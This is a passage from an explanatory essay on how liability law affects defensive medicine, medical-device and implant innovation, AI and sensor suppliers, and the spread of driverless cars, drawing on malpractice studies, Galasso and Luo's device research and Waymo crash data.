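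The military findings differ from these partly because the legal change was much larger. A cap reduces what the insurer pays and may discourage some suits, but a doctor can still spend years defending one. The Texas, Georgia and South Carolina laws went further than caps, but doctors in those states had learned to practise under the old rule, and many hospitals kept earning money from scans. On military bases, the rule was decades old and doctors were more often on salary. Frakes (2015, *University of Chicago Law Review*) presents evidence that defensive medicine depends on how much doctors gain financially from providing excessive care.

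### What doctors say about their own motives

Doctors' own accounts suggest that defensive medicine is a much bigger problem. In *Defensive Medicine in Israel*, a survey of 889 Israeli specialists by Asher, Greenberg-Dotan and colleagues (2012), 60% said they practised defensive medicine and 40% said they saw every patient as a potential lawsuit. *Internal Medicine Residents and the Practice of Defensive Medicine* cites an American study in which 28% of doctors' orders and 13% of costs were judged at least partly defensive. Physician's Weekly quotes an estimate that needless care caused by fear of lawsuits costs $210 billion a year.

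These numbers differ from the 5% in the military study partly because they measure different things. A doctor who orders one unnecessary scan a year can truthfully answer yes to the question the Israeli doctors were asked, so the 60% doesn't measure how much unnecessary care they order. The American figure of 28% of orders is fairly close to the 22% fall in testing on military bases. Tests are a small part of the cost of a hospital stay, so a large cut in testing can reduce spending only slightly.

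Mixed motives explain more of the gap between surveys and natural experiments. Suppose a doctor orders 100 scans, and fear of a lawsuit plays some part in 28 of them. The doctor would have ordered 20 of those anyway, because the patient was worried or the scan was hospital routine. A survey would count 28 defensive scans, but abolishing lawsuits would eliminate only eight. Natural experiments measure the eight, which is the number a legislator needs.

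Doctors may also overestimate their risk. *The practice of defensive medicine among hospital doctors in the United Kingdom* surveyed 204 doctors. Of these, 14% had direct experience of litigation, and 91% thought claims were increasing. Doctors who fear lawsuits seem to order more tests. Insurance Journal's *Tougher State Malpractice Laws May Not Reduce Defensive Medicine* (2014) mentions a study in which Medicare patients had more tests and emergency referrals when their doctors worried more about malpractice. But cautious doctors might both worry more and test more, whatever the law. Schneider, in *Defensive medicine tied to physician perceptions, not damage caps*, reports research that linked defensive practice to doctors' perceptions of risk and not to whether their state capped damages.

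The natural experiments can understate defensive medicine. They measure net changes, so a rise in risky operations can offset a fall in unnecessary scans, whereas a survey can count both ordering the scans and avoiding the operations as defensive. Military doctors also train alongside civilian ones and read the same guidelines. If decades of lawsuits have made a particular scan routine everywhere, doctors will keep ordering it for patients who can't sue. The 5% is therefore probably a better estimate of what immunity would save at first than of everything lawsuits have added to the cost of medical care.

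### The standard that courts apply

Caps limit the damages for falling below the standard of care, but they don't change the standard, which courts usually base on what other doctors do. Frakes and Jena argue that this is why liability seems to have so little independent influence. If the law requires doctors to do what they already do, raising or lowering the penalty won't change most doctors' behavior very much.

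Changing the standard of care has had a clearer effect. Many states once judged doctors by local custom, then switched to a national standard. If surgeons perform an operation on 20 people per 1,000 nationally, but on 10 per 1,000 in one county and 30 in another, surgeons in both counties are following normal practice under the local rule. Under the national rule, those in the first county could be sued for operating too little and those in the second for operating too much.

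Frakes, Frank and Seabury (2015) found in *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?* that local surgery rates moved toward the national rate after states made the switch, especially in rural counties. Frakes (2013) had estimated that the switch closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a state's use of various treatments and tests and the national level. These responses are large compared with the responses to caps. In the imaginary counties, closing half the gap would raise one county's rate by five operations per 1,000 and lower the other's by the same amount. The two changes would cancel out in a study of average spending, making it look as if doctors had ignored the law.

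The emergency-room laws fit this account reasonably well. The gross negligence standard let doctors fall further below normal care before they became liable, but a brain scan for a bad headache remained normal care. Doctors could order fewer scans with less legal risk, but the laws gave them no new reason to do so.

Whether the fear of lawsuits encourages or discourages the use of AI depends on what hospitals already do. As long as radiologists read every scan, a hospital that adds software to their work follows standard practice, and one that lets the software work alone departs from it. Suppose a radiologist costs $40 a scan and the software $5. Liability then favours the $45 combination over the $5 replacement, even if the software alone is just as accurate. Lawsuits could therefore increase the amount of AI in medicine while blocking the use that saves the most money.

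The measured effects of immunity, 5% on spending and 4% on caesareans, suggest that this pressure would seldom outweigh a large difference in cost or accuracy. But these estimates come from established treatments, where doctors know roughly what a court expects. With a new tool, doctors would have to guess, and they may guess cautiously. If most hospitals later relied on the software, the pressure would reverse, because a hospital without it would be departing from normal care. Judging by the surgery studies, rural hospitals might then change the most.

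## Do lawsuits slow the development and spread of new medical technology?

Fear of lawsuits affects which tools doctors use, so it also affects what companies invent. A law that reduces this fear should shrink the market for devices that protect doctors from lawsuits and expand the market for better but riskier ones.

Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, counted medical-instrument patents in each American state from 1985 to 2005 and looked at what happened when states capped damages for pain and suffering. Patenting was about 14% lower under a cap, and most of the drop came after five years. Patents on non-medical measuring instruments did not change. So the threat of malpractice suits seems, on balance, to have encouraged people to invent medical devices.

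The drop was largest in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and negligible in dentistry and optics. It came mainly from inventors in the states that passed the caps, and a sizeable part came from practising doctors who invent devices.

It is less clear that patients lost much. Later patents tend to cite important ones more often, and caps had no measurable effect on the most-cited or least-cited patents, so the decline was among those in between. Doctors may have bought some of the missing devices mainly for protection in court, as they do when they order unnecessary scans. Galasso and Luo did not follow patients, so their results cannot show how many of those devices would have prevented an injury.

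### Hospital records as evidence

Fear of lawsuits can also discourage buyers from adopting a technology that prevents mistakes, if it makes mistakes easier to prove. An electronic medical record can warn a doctor that a patient is allergic to a drug. It can also log when a nurse opened a test result and how long it took anyone to act on it. If the patient sues, their lawyer can request that log during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents and data.

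Amalia Miller of the University of Virginia and Catherine Tucker of MIT found in *Electronic Discovery and the Adoption of Information Technology* that hospitals bought fewer electronic record systems where plaintiffs could more easily use the records in court. Cision's press release on the study, *Malpractice litigation's effect on electronic medical records (EMR) adoption*, explains that a lawyer can easily keep searching the data for damning evidence, while evidence that clears the hospital is much harder to find.

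Detailed records don't always hurt the defendant. Ransbotham, Overby and Jernigan (2021) note in *Electronic Trace Data and Legal Outcomes* that such records may help settle a malpractice claim sooner by making clear what happened, or prolong it because there is so much to read.

The release on Miller and Tucker's work recommends clearer rules on which electronic data courts will allow, so that hospitals can better predict what the records will cost them. Such rules would leave patients free to sue. Keeping the records out of court would probably speed adoption more, but it would make good claims harder to prove. AI tools raise the same difficulty, because a diagnostic program that stores its recommendations next to the doctor's decisions creates a record of every time the doctor overruled it and was wrong.

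### Research spending by manufacturers

Manufacturers face product liability directly. The broadest evidence on how they respond is still Viscusi and Moore's 1993 study, which is not specific to medicine. It linked liability to more research spending, except where liability costs were very high. At average liability costs, the estimated increase in research spending relative to sales was 15%. The effect was greater for product research than for research on production methods, which makes sense if firms were trying to avoid claims over their designs.

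Galasso and Luo cite this result as evidence against the common belief that liability discourages innovation, whereas Viscusi, in the Cato Institute article, emphasises the harm at the top of the range. He suspects that courts are biased against new kinds of risk. As support, he points out that liability costs are high relative to sales in industries with rapid technological change or many patents, and lower in industries whose firms introduce no new products. But the same pattern would appear if new products injured more people while their makers were still learning how the products fail.

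### Device makers while lawsuits last

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, studied what firms do after they are sued. They followed 45 leading makers of medical devices from 1995 to 2020 and recorded, for each year and product category, whether each firm applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to market a new device. During that time, 16 of the firms faced a total of 37 mass litigations, in which one federal court handles the early stages of many similar suits. These litigations included 215,483 cases.

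In the categories that attracted litigation, a firm had a 37% chance of applying for at least one new device in a year without active lawsuits. The chance fell by about 40%, to roughly 22%, while lawsuits were under way. A typical mass litigation lasts seven years, so a firm would apply for a new device in about 1.5 of those years instead of 2.6.

Rivals in the same category that had not been sued also introduced fewer new products, but their decline was only about half as large as the defendants'. Neighbouring categories showed no decline. Defendants introduced slightly more products elsewhere in the same medical specialty, and they did not patent less. New product introductions returned to their earlier rate around the second year after the litigation ended.

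So engineers seem to have kept inventing while their companies delayed the launch of new products. One likely reason is that companies feared, as aircraft manufacturers did, that plaintiffs would use a redesign as evidence that the old design was defective. The timing supports this explanation, because launches stayed low until the litigation ended, however long it lasted. If companies had only needed time to develop a safer device, launches should have picked up in the later years of a long litigation. A faster legal process might therefore bring some devices to patients years sooner without reducing anyone's compensation.

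Problems with a device could cause both the lawsuits and the slowdown, so Galasso and Luo adjusted for reported accidents and, over a shorter period, for product recalls. They also used two features of federal policy that changed the chance of a lawsuit for reasons unrelated to such problems.

Between 1999 and 2019 the FDA let makers of about 100 types of medical device report accidents and malfunctions in summary form. It kept the resulting 5.8 million reports in an unpublished database that few people knew about. Lawyers search the FDA's public database for potential cases. More public reports made litigation more likely, but more hidden reports did not, so two products with similar accident records could face different risks of lawsuits.

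The other source of variation was the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic*. The court held that federal law preempts state suits over features, such as a device's design, that the FDA has examined in its strictest form of review. Lawsuits over devices that had passed that review became less common relative to lawsuits over other high-risk devices. With either source of variation, Galasso and Luo again found that litigation reduced the number of new products, and the estimated effect was larger than in the simple comparison.

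They also tried to measure safety. Devices introduced during litigation later had fewer accident reports than earlier devices, and a smaller share of those reports involved death or injury. Devices introduced after the litigation did even better. While firms were being sued, a larger share of the patents they filed mentioned safety or product failures, but that share later returned to normal.

These results are encouraging but weak, because Galasso and Luo had no data on how many patients received each device. A new implant with 100 reported injuries has a higher injury rate than an old one with 300 if only a tenth as many people have it. Doctors might also have avoided using the products on their sickest patients once they learned of the lawsuits.

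The sample consists of leading firms, which can usually pay for a long legal fight with revenue from other products. Such a fight may bankrupt a small company, which would give its injured customers a reason to look for someone else to sue.

### Five cents' worth of plastic

Galasso and Luo (2019) trace what happened after one such bankruptcy in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, a draft of a study published in 2022. In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw joint implants. The FDA approved its implant in 1983 and surgeons liked it, but some years later they found that many of the implants were breaking up and patients were losing bone. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied a polymer for the implants.

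DuPont faced 651 lawsuits from 1,605 patients and spouses. It won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, and the company's total revenue from the implants was a few thousand dollars.

American courts had long protected suppliers of ordinary materials that were not themselves defective, and DuPont had warned its customers that it did not make the polymer for medical use. These protections helped DuPont win, but it still had to pay for its legal defense.

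In hindsight, DuPont could have covered that expense by charging a higher price. If its revenue was $5,000, it had supplied 100,000 implants, and the lawsuits cost it $400 for each one. Patients and insurers might well have paid another $400 for a working jaw joint. But DuPont would have had to predict the cost and then charge implant makers 8,000 times the usual price for a standard plastic. They could have avoided the increase by buying the same plastic from a wholesaler.

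In January 1993, DuPont told customers that it would stop selling materials for permanent implants within about a year. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning, which had supplied silicone, had already stopped in 1992 as suits over silicone breast implants spread. In a survey commissioned by the device industry, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers and gave fear of lawsuits as their main reason. Many of the remaining suppliers wanted customers to promise to cover their legal costs and prove they had the insurance to do so.

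Galasso and Luo explain the decision with a simple model, illustrated here with made-up numbers. Suppose a material costs almost nothing to produce, and the amounts device makers would pay for a unit are spread evenly from $0 to $100. The supplier earns most by charging $50, and half of the device makers buy. If each sale also brings $40 of expected legal costs, the best price rises to $70, and only 30% buy. Once the legal costs exceed $100, no price is profitable, and the supplier leaves. Its other customers are unaffected, so it has almost as much reason as before to develop new materials.

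To test this, Galasso and Luo sorted American medical-device patents from 1985 to 1995 into 2,696 narrow technical classes. They compared the classes made up mostly of implants with all the others, before and after Vitek's bankruptcy, and left out jaw and breast implants because those products had problems of their own. After 1990, implant classes averaged about 0.98 patents a year, 36% fewer than the 1.54 expected if they had kept pace with other devices. The gap did not exist before 1990, and it widened as more suppliers withdrew. Patenting of the affected polymers did not fall, even at DuPont, so a study of only the company being sued would have missed the damage to innovation.

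Evidence from foreign firms helps to rule out other reasons why implants might have fallen behind, such as patients losing confidence in them or implant makers fearing suits of their own. Foreign firms sold to the same American patients under the same law but could more easily buy materials abroad. Their implant patents fell behind by about 0.11 a year per class, compared with 0.45 for American firms. Foreign firms held fewer American patents to begin with, which explains part of the difference. But there was also no clear decline in the implant patents that the British, French and German offices granted to non-American applicants, and American hospitals did not perform fewer implant operations.

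The loss affected firms of every size, though it was smallest for the six with the most patents, which could more easily insure their suppliers or find new ones. In Galasso and Luo's preferred estimate, applications to sell the riskiest types of implant also fell by about half relative to similar devices.

They estimate that the lost devices would have been worth $4.1 billion to $11.9 billion a year across four common types of implant. They describe the calculation as illustrative. It does not fully count the injuries that patients avoided because some flawed devices never appeared, and Vitek's flawed implant had also been a promising new product.

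### The 1998 exemption

Congress limited vaccine makers' liability in 1986, after several had left the market, and did something similar for implant suppliers in 1998. The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act lets a supplier of materials or components leave a lawsuit early if it did not help design, test or produce the implant and what it supplied was not itself defective or dangerous. By 2016 suppliers had invoked the Act in five cases and won all of them.

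Implant patenting by American firms caught up with patenting of other devices four or five years after the Act passed. The Act may not be the only cause, because implant makers had also found other materials and offered suppliers better protection in their contracts. Implant patenting did not then rise above its old level relative to other devices, which suggests that the inventions missing from the 1990s were lost rather than postponed.

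DuPont had been winning its trials anyway, so the Act probably cost patients little in court awards. But it removed the chance of a settlement from a supplier that wanted to avoid the expense of a trial. For patients whose implant maker was bankrupt, such a settlement may have been the only money available.

| Study | Who was exposed to lawsuits | What it measured | Size of effect | Evidence on safety |
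|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galasso and Luo, damages caps | Doctors | Medical-instrument patents | 14% lower when caps reduced liability | None |
| Miller and Tucker | Hospitals | Purchases of electronic record systems | Lower where records were easier to use in court | None |
| Viscusi and Moore | Large manufacturers | Research spending relative to sales | 15% higher at average liability costs, lower at very high ones | None |
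| Galasso and Luo, device litigation | Device makers | Chance of applying to market a new device | About 40% lower during litigation | Accident reports and patent texts |
| Galasso and Luo, implants | Material suppliers | Implant patents | 36% lower | None |

Comparing each party's legal costs with what it earned from the product explains the apparent contradiction in the table. Device makers could lose a great deal in court, but they also made the profits, so they had good reason to fix the product and stay in the market. DuPont's legal bill was thousands of times its revenue from selling plastic for jaw implants, and no improvement to the plastic would have prevented the suits.

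### Suppliers of AI models and sensors

Galasso and Luo expect other industries to lose suppliers in this way under three conditions. A few large companies that also sell to many other markets supply an essential input, many of their customers are small enough to go bankrupt over a claim, and the risks are too hard to predict for suppliers and customers to divide them by contract. Galasso and Luo name AI and robotics as likely examples, but they are extrapolating from implants and present no evidence that AI suppliers have withdrawn.

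The first two conditions fit general-purpose AI models well. A start-up might use a large developer's model to check prescriptions for errors. If the developer earns two cents a check, and one check in a million leads to a lawsuit that costs it $100,000 to defend, its legal costs average ten cents a check, five times what it earns. If such checks are a tiny part of its business, the easiest response is to forbid medical use. It may do so even if the tool prevents far more errors than it causes, because it earns nothing from the errors prevented.

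However, contracts should be easier for AI developers than they were for DuPont. A developer that sells access to its model over the internet deals directly with its customers and can see how they use the model. It can charge medical companies more, or require them to carry insurance, without wholesalers undercutting it. The start-up may also be able to switch to a competing model, although it would have to test its product again, whereas implant makers often had no alternative supplier.

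A model can also play a larger part in causing an injury than a plastic does. If the checking tool approves a fatal dose because the model misread the patient's chart, the fault is in what the developer supplied. An exemption worded like the 1998 Act might not cover that case, because the Act excludes defective components. Extending it to that case would protect the company best able to correct the error. Part of the reasoning behind the Act still applies, since the start-up knows which patients and drugs the tool will handle and the developer may not. But the developer knows far more than the start-up about how its model fails.

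Sensors are closer to polymers in this respect. A camera that works as specified does not decide when a car should brake, so a lawsuit over that decision has little to do with the camera's maker. Whether the maker would leave the market depends on how much of its income comes from that market. A company that earns $500 a car from laser sensors and sells mostly to carmakers would be giving up its main business. One that sells the same $2 chip for phones, toys and delivery robots could stop supplying the robots and lose little income.

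## Is liability slowing driverless cars?

Driverless cars allow a more direct test than aircraft or implants, because one company's cars have now driven enough miles without a driver to compare their crashes with those of human drivers.

Engineers sort automated cars into levels. A Level 2 car steers and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and stays responsible. A Level 3 car drives itself in limited conditions, such as slow motorway traffic, and the driver may look away until the system signals them to take over. A Level 4 car, such as a Waymo robotaxi, needs no driver within the area and conditions its maker has chosen.

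### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety page, Waymo compares its crashes on ordinary streets with an estimate for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Its figures imply about 1,020 injury crashes for human drivers and 183 for Waymo, or 82% fewer. For crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, they imply about 58 and three, or 95% fewer. Allowing for chance, and assuming the human rate is exactly right, these counts are consistent with a true reduction of 79% to 85% in injury crashes and 85% to 99% in crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

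The gains vary by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections where human drivers would have had 404, and seven with pedestrians where human drivers would have had 93. They did least well in rear-end crashes, with 88 injury crashes against 169.

The independent study by Teoh and colleagues covers fewer miles, about 50 million through 2024, but for each type of crash it gives a 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well.

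| Crashes a person might report to the police | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers' | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 68% lower | 60% to 75% lower |
| Non-fatal injury | 81% lower | 68% to 89% lower |
| Waymo hits the car in front | 91% lower | 63% to 98% lower |
| Car behind hits Waymo | 40% lower | 65% lower to 3% higher |
| Side-on or angled collision | 61% lower | 41% to 74% lower |
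| Single vehicle | 85% lower | 60% to 94% lower |
| Pedestrian | 76% lower | 97% lower to 69% higher |
| Cyclist | 19% higher | 62% lower to 269% higher |

The last two rows are based on one pedestrian crash and three cyclist crashes, so they show almost nothing. Waymo's later figures are more informative. They include nine cyclist injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 65.

Much of the gap between the two comparisons comes from how they estimate human crash rates. In San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. Waymo gives more weight to the crowded streets its cars use and adds an estimate for unreported crashes, while Teoh and colleagues count police reports across the whole urban area. Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is still 55% lower than Teoh and colleagues' human rate for all the cities, 1.49. That comparison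 disadvantages Waymo, because its count includes minor complaints that would never reach a police report.

Waymo's injury-crash rate is lower partly because many of its cars are empty. About half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied had nobody inside. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's California miles are driven without a passenger. Counting only miles with a passenger would roughly double Waymo's injury-crash rate and shrink the 82% reduction to about 64%. Human taxis also drive empty between fares, so this correction matters mainly when a robotaxi replaces a private car.

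Insurance claims come closer to what a maker might have to pay. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims from 25.3 million driverless miles with 500,000 claims from more than 200 billion miles of human driving, according to the Reason Foundation. The driverless cars had nine property damage claims, 88% fewer than human drivers would have had. The 92% reduction in injury claims mentioned earlier rests on only two claims, so the true reduction could be as low as about 70%. The study, which Waymo helped conduct, counted claims but did not measure their cost.

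Teoh and colleagues also judged that Waymo's car was, or might have been, the main contributor to ten of its 64 crashes, or 0.2 per million miles. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so if one driver in each is mainly to blame, people cause about 2.3 per million miles, 11 times as many. The companies write the crash descriptions, which may be biased in the cars' favor, but the ratio is close to the one from insurance claims. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a review of 78 of the more serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026, also found that many involved bad mistakes by other drivers.

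### Deaths, and other companies

Nobody yet knows whether driverless cars kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles. At the human rate in their data, about 1.1 would be expected, so an equally deadly fleet would have a one in three chance of having none. At the same rate, about six would be expected over 271 million miles. Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because, it says, it has too few miles to detect a difference.

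Because the expected count is six, how a few odd cases are classified could decide the result. In August 2026, a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). A comparison of fatal crashes regardless of fault might count that death against Waymo.

Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a 2016 RAND paper which calculated that proving a car's safety on deaths and injuries would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. Waymo has reached the bottom of that range. The post also quotes a neurosurgeon who calls driverless cars a "public health breakthrough" and an author who says that regulators would have halted a drug trial with so many deaths. But people die in trials of cancer drugs, and the monitors check whether more die with the drug than without it. *We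 Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) adds that there are many better ways to make roads safer. Zipper is right that we don't know whether robotaxis are safer on deaths, but the evidence that they are safer on injuries is now strong in Waymo's cities.

These results don't carry over to other makers. Teoh and colleagues compared only Waymo with human drivers because no other company published enough mileage, and they warn that the results may not hold for Waymo's future cities. They judged 35% of Cruise's reported incidents serious enough that someone might have called the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's. These percentages don't measure how often Cruise's cars crashed, which would require its mileage.

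### What has held the cars back

Waymo's cars drove about 120 million miles in 2025 and 100 million in the first half of 2026. Hubbard reports that they completed 1.53 million rides in California alone in September 2026. But Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so at its mid-2026 pace Waymo accounts for roughly one in every 16,000 of those miles.

Driverless cars are spreading slowly partly because they still make mistakes that have nothing to do with liability. *Autonomous Vehicles Hit Bumps in the Road*, published by the Casualty Actuarial Society, an American professional body for insurance mathematicians, describes a blackout that darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025. More pedestrians than usual crossed the streets, and the robotaxis could not interpret one another's hesitation and caused gridlock. Waymo also recalled cars in Austin that had failed to stop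 for school buses, and passengers have reported cars stopping in front of oncoming trains. Waymo's record includes no city with much snow and too few freeway miles to compare with human drivers.

A single bad crash can end a company's driverless car programme. Uber's programme shut down after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise's shut down after one of its cars dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in 2023. Cruise stopped driverless service within weeks, when California suspended its permits, long before any court could have set damages. The Casualty Actuarial Society says that China's industry ministry also scaled back its plans for driverless taxis after an accident killed three university students.

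Elsewhere companies lack legal permission to operate. Dozens of American states have passed laws that allow automated driving, but a District of Columbia bill on driverless cars was still stalled in November 2026. Where the law requires a driver, cheaper insurance would not let companies operate without one.

Unions want the law to require a person in self-driving trucks. The Teamsters backed California bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have done this for heavy trucks, and the governor vetoed both. But a company planning a truck network still had to allow for the chance that the next governor would sign a similar bill.

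Federal vehicle standards were written for cars with steering wheels and pedals. A manufacturer that leaves them out may need an exemption, which normally covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. Waymo avoids the problem by installing its equipment in cars that still have steering wheels, so the rule limits new designs more than it limits robotaxis in general.

Cost matters everywhere. The cars carry expensive sensors, and when half their miles are driven without passengers, each paid mile has to cover insurance and other per-mile costs for two miles.

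A company needs permission to operate in a city at all, and technical limits and cost then determine how fast it grows there. Liability adds to the cost and can make a company more cautious about technical limits. If liability matters much, it should visibly affect insurance prices, which states companies choose to operate in, or the kinds of car that makers are willing to sell.

### Insurance prices

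Waymo publishes its crashes but not what it pays for insurance, so its insurance cost per mile can't be compared with a human driver's. The Swiss Re study allows a rough comparison of claims instead. Human drivers would have had about 75 property claims and 25 injury claims where Waymo had nine and two. Claims against Waymo would therefore have to cost between eight and 12 times as much each, on average, to cost as much in total as those against human drivers.

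A few enormous claims could slow driverless cars. In August 2025 a federal jury in Florida awarded $243 million against Tesla over a crash involving Autopilot, a Level 2 driver-assistance system. That sum would come to 90 cents for each driverless mile Waymo had covered by June 2026. For a fleet covering 200 million miles a year, one such award every ten years would cost about 12 cents a mile.

Insurers also find it hard to price cities and software they have never seen. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* calculates how much weight an insurer should give a city's own record, with the rest going to the average for all cities. Using 116 million Waymo miles from four cities, it puts that weight at only 12% to 46%. If a city has had half as many crashes as average, the insurer should charge 94% of the average price at a weight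 of 12%, and 77% at a weight of 46%.

More than 90% of those miles came from three cities, and each software release changes the risk. With the usual starting assumptions, the model's forecasts for new cities ranged over several orders of magnitude, and narrower forecasts required tighter assumptions. An insurer quoting for a new company in a new city would rely heavily on judgment.

That uncertainty costs Alphabet, Waymo's owner, very little, because it can pay claims itself. Amazon owns Zoox, Waymo's main American rival in driverless taxis. Having two such rich owners in the market fits the prediction that liability leaves a new market to rich firms, but developing a driverless car costs so much that the market might look the same without lawsuits. Waymo's growth therefore can't show how many smaller companies never started because of liability.

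Insurance may also speed up automation. The insurer Lemonade now rewards customers for miles driven with Tesla's Full Self-Driving, another Level 2 system, because it sees "far fewer accidents", according to the Casualty Actuarial Society. When a driver's own policy covers crashes, a system that reduces them can lower the premium without its maker first taking on the liability.

### Does deployment follow state liability law?

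Tough liability law has not kept Waymo out of California, where the San Francisco and Los Angeles areas account for 55% of its driverless miles. The state's supreme court led the country in adopting strict product liability in 1963. Once an injured person in California shows that a product's design caused the harm, the maker may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers, whereas in most states that burden stays with the victim.

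California has also added duties for operators. Under AB 1777, in force since July 2026, police can send the maker a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, since the car has no driver to ticket. The notices go to the state's motor vehicle department, which controls the company's permits. The law does not determine who pays for an injury, so its main burden on a company with a good record is the risk that repeated notices could threaten its permit.

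Five cities are too few to isolate the effect of liability law. Waymo also had other reasons to operate in California, including its origins there, the mild weather, and the many customers for rides in San Francisco. The pattern does rule out liability costs so high that no company would operate under plaintiff-friendly rules, but Waymo might still have grown faster with less exposure to liability.

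### Why carmakers dropped Level 3

A carmaker that feared lawsuits would sell Level 2 systems rather than Level 3. If a car crashes under a Level 3 system while its driver is reading email, as the system allows, the driver has a good defence and the victim will seek compensation from the maker. Under Level 2 the driver should have been watching the road, so the driver is the natural defendant.

In 2026 BMW and Mercedes-Benz, the first makers to win European approval for Level 3, both moved away from it. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) reports that both companies judged the technology expensive and usable in few situations. BMW introduced its version in March 2024 and planned to remove it from the 7 Series in April 2026. A spokesperson cited limited customer benefit and a lack of demand, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*.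 The option cost €6,000 and worked only on motorways with physically separated lanes, at up to 60 km/h, which in practice means traffic jams.

Movemnt's *BMW and Mercedes scrap plans for Level 3 autonomy* says that the companies cited regulatory challenges as well as weak demand. Dealership Guy News' *Eyes-off driving dreams are getting a reality check for several major automakers* (2026) lists liability alongside cost and safety, but it is describing carmakers in general. FleetPoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy* also raises the question of who is responsible in a crash, but it attributes BMW's decision to costly sensors and computers, the need for approval in many markets, and buyers who would not pay thousands extra. Reporters do not include liability among the reasons they attribute to BMW itself.

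A company might not admit to fearing lawsuits, so it is worth estimating what liability could have cost BMW. Suppose an owner used the system in suitable traffic for 50 hours a year over ten years, at an average of 30 km/h. The system would drive about 9,300 miles. If it did as much harm as the human driver in the earlier example, 20 cents a mile, and BMW paid for all of it, the bill would be under $1,900. That is a noticeable share of the price of a €6,000 option, but it would not explain cancelling it. Crashes in slow traffic also do less harm than most. A few very large awards could raise the figure, but the lack of buyers is enough to explain the cancellation.

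BMW's replacement also does more for most drivers. S&P Global Mobility (2026) describes a Level 2 system that allows hands-off motorway driving at up to 130 km/h, changes lanes when the driver confirms with a glance, and costs a fraction as much as the old option. The firm expects sales of such systems, known as Level 2+, to grow much faster than sales of Level 3 systems between 2026 and 2030.

Dealership Guy News reports that Ford plans an eyes-off system for a roughly $30,000 electric pickup due in 2027, and that General Motors plans one for a Cadillac in 2028. If fear of lawsuits had made German carmakers pull back, American companies with most of their customers in the United States would probably have pulled back too.

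Makers of Level 2 systems can still be held liable, as the Tesla award showed. The jury found Tesla partly liable even though the driver was not watching the road, and the Casualty Actuarial Society says that Tesla's marketing had contributed to his false sense of security. If courts keep reaching such verdicts, the legal advantage of Level 2 will shrink. Until then, the difference in liability gives makers a modest reason to keep a person formally in charge, much as hospitals have a reason to keep a radiologist beside the software. It is doubtful that this is safer, since people find it hard to keep watching a system that seldom fails.

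### Trucks

Trucking companies, like other employers, already pay for much of the harm their drivers do. Federal rules generally require at least $750,000 of insurance coverage for interstate freight, 30 times the usual minimum for a private motorist. In the adoption condition, s_H is therefore higher for a truck than for a family car, so an automated truck faces a smaller legal disadvantage.

Awards in trucking cases are larger, though. FreightWaves' *Autonomous trucking faces growing product liability risks* describes a $160 million verdict against Daimler Truck North America in 2024, after a truck's roof caved in and paralysed the driver, and a $462 million verdict against the trailer maker Wabash over a 2019 crash in which a drunk driver hit the back of one of its trailers. People were driving in both cases, so equipment makers face this risk with or without automation. Wabash later settled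 for about $30 million, less than a tenth of the verdict. A payment of that size would cost 30 cents a mile if spread over 100 million miles of driverless trucking, or 3 cents a mile over a billion.

More companies also share the blame when an automated truck crashes. One firm typically builds the truck, another writes the driving software and a third runs the fleet. Tray Gober, an Austin personal injury lawyer who handles driverless-car cases, told FreightWaves that lawyers sue everyone in the chain. Each firm must then insure against an unpredictable share of the damages, and three policies may cost more than one. The firms could reduce that cost by agreeing in advance who will pay.

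Gober would apply the design-defect test even to crashes that other drivers cause. In one Austin crash, a car hit another vehicle and bounced into a driverless one. Gober accepts that the driverless car was not at fault, but would still ask whether a better-designed car could have anticipated the impact and swerved. That theory could make Waymo pay for crashes caused by other people's mistakes, which are most of the crashes its cars are in. If Waymo were liable for all 64 crashes in Teoh and colleagues' data, while human drivers were liable only for crashes they mainly caused, its advantage over them would fall from 11-to-1 to less than 2-to-1. In practice, the careless driver would usually owe part of the damages.

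### The argument over trial lawyers

In *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, a July *Washington Examiner* column, Carney (2026) calls the industry that profits from car accidents the biggest obstacle to safer cars. Trial lawyers do have a financial motive to oppose driverless cars. Over 25.3 million miles, human drivers would have produced about 25 injury claims, and Waymo produced two. Even if each claim against Waymo were worth ten times as much to lawyers, they would earn less in total. Gober says he wants fewer crashes, and thinks companies are rushing to market with cars that can't yet handle the freedom their makers give them.

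Carney's charge concerns lawyers' political influence rather than the cost of their lawsuits. Lobbying could keep driverless cars out of a state even if liability costs there would be trivial. Limiting damages would not directly reduce lobbying, although it might appease opponents or provoke more of them.

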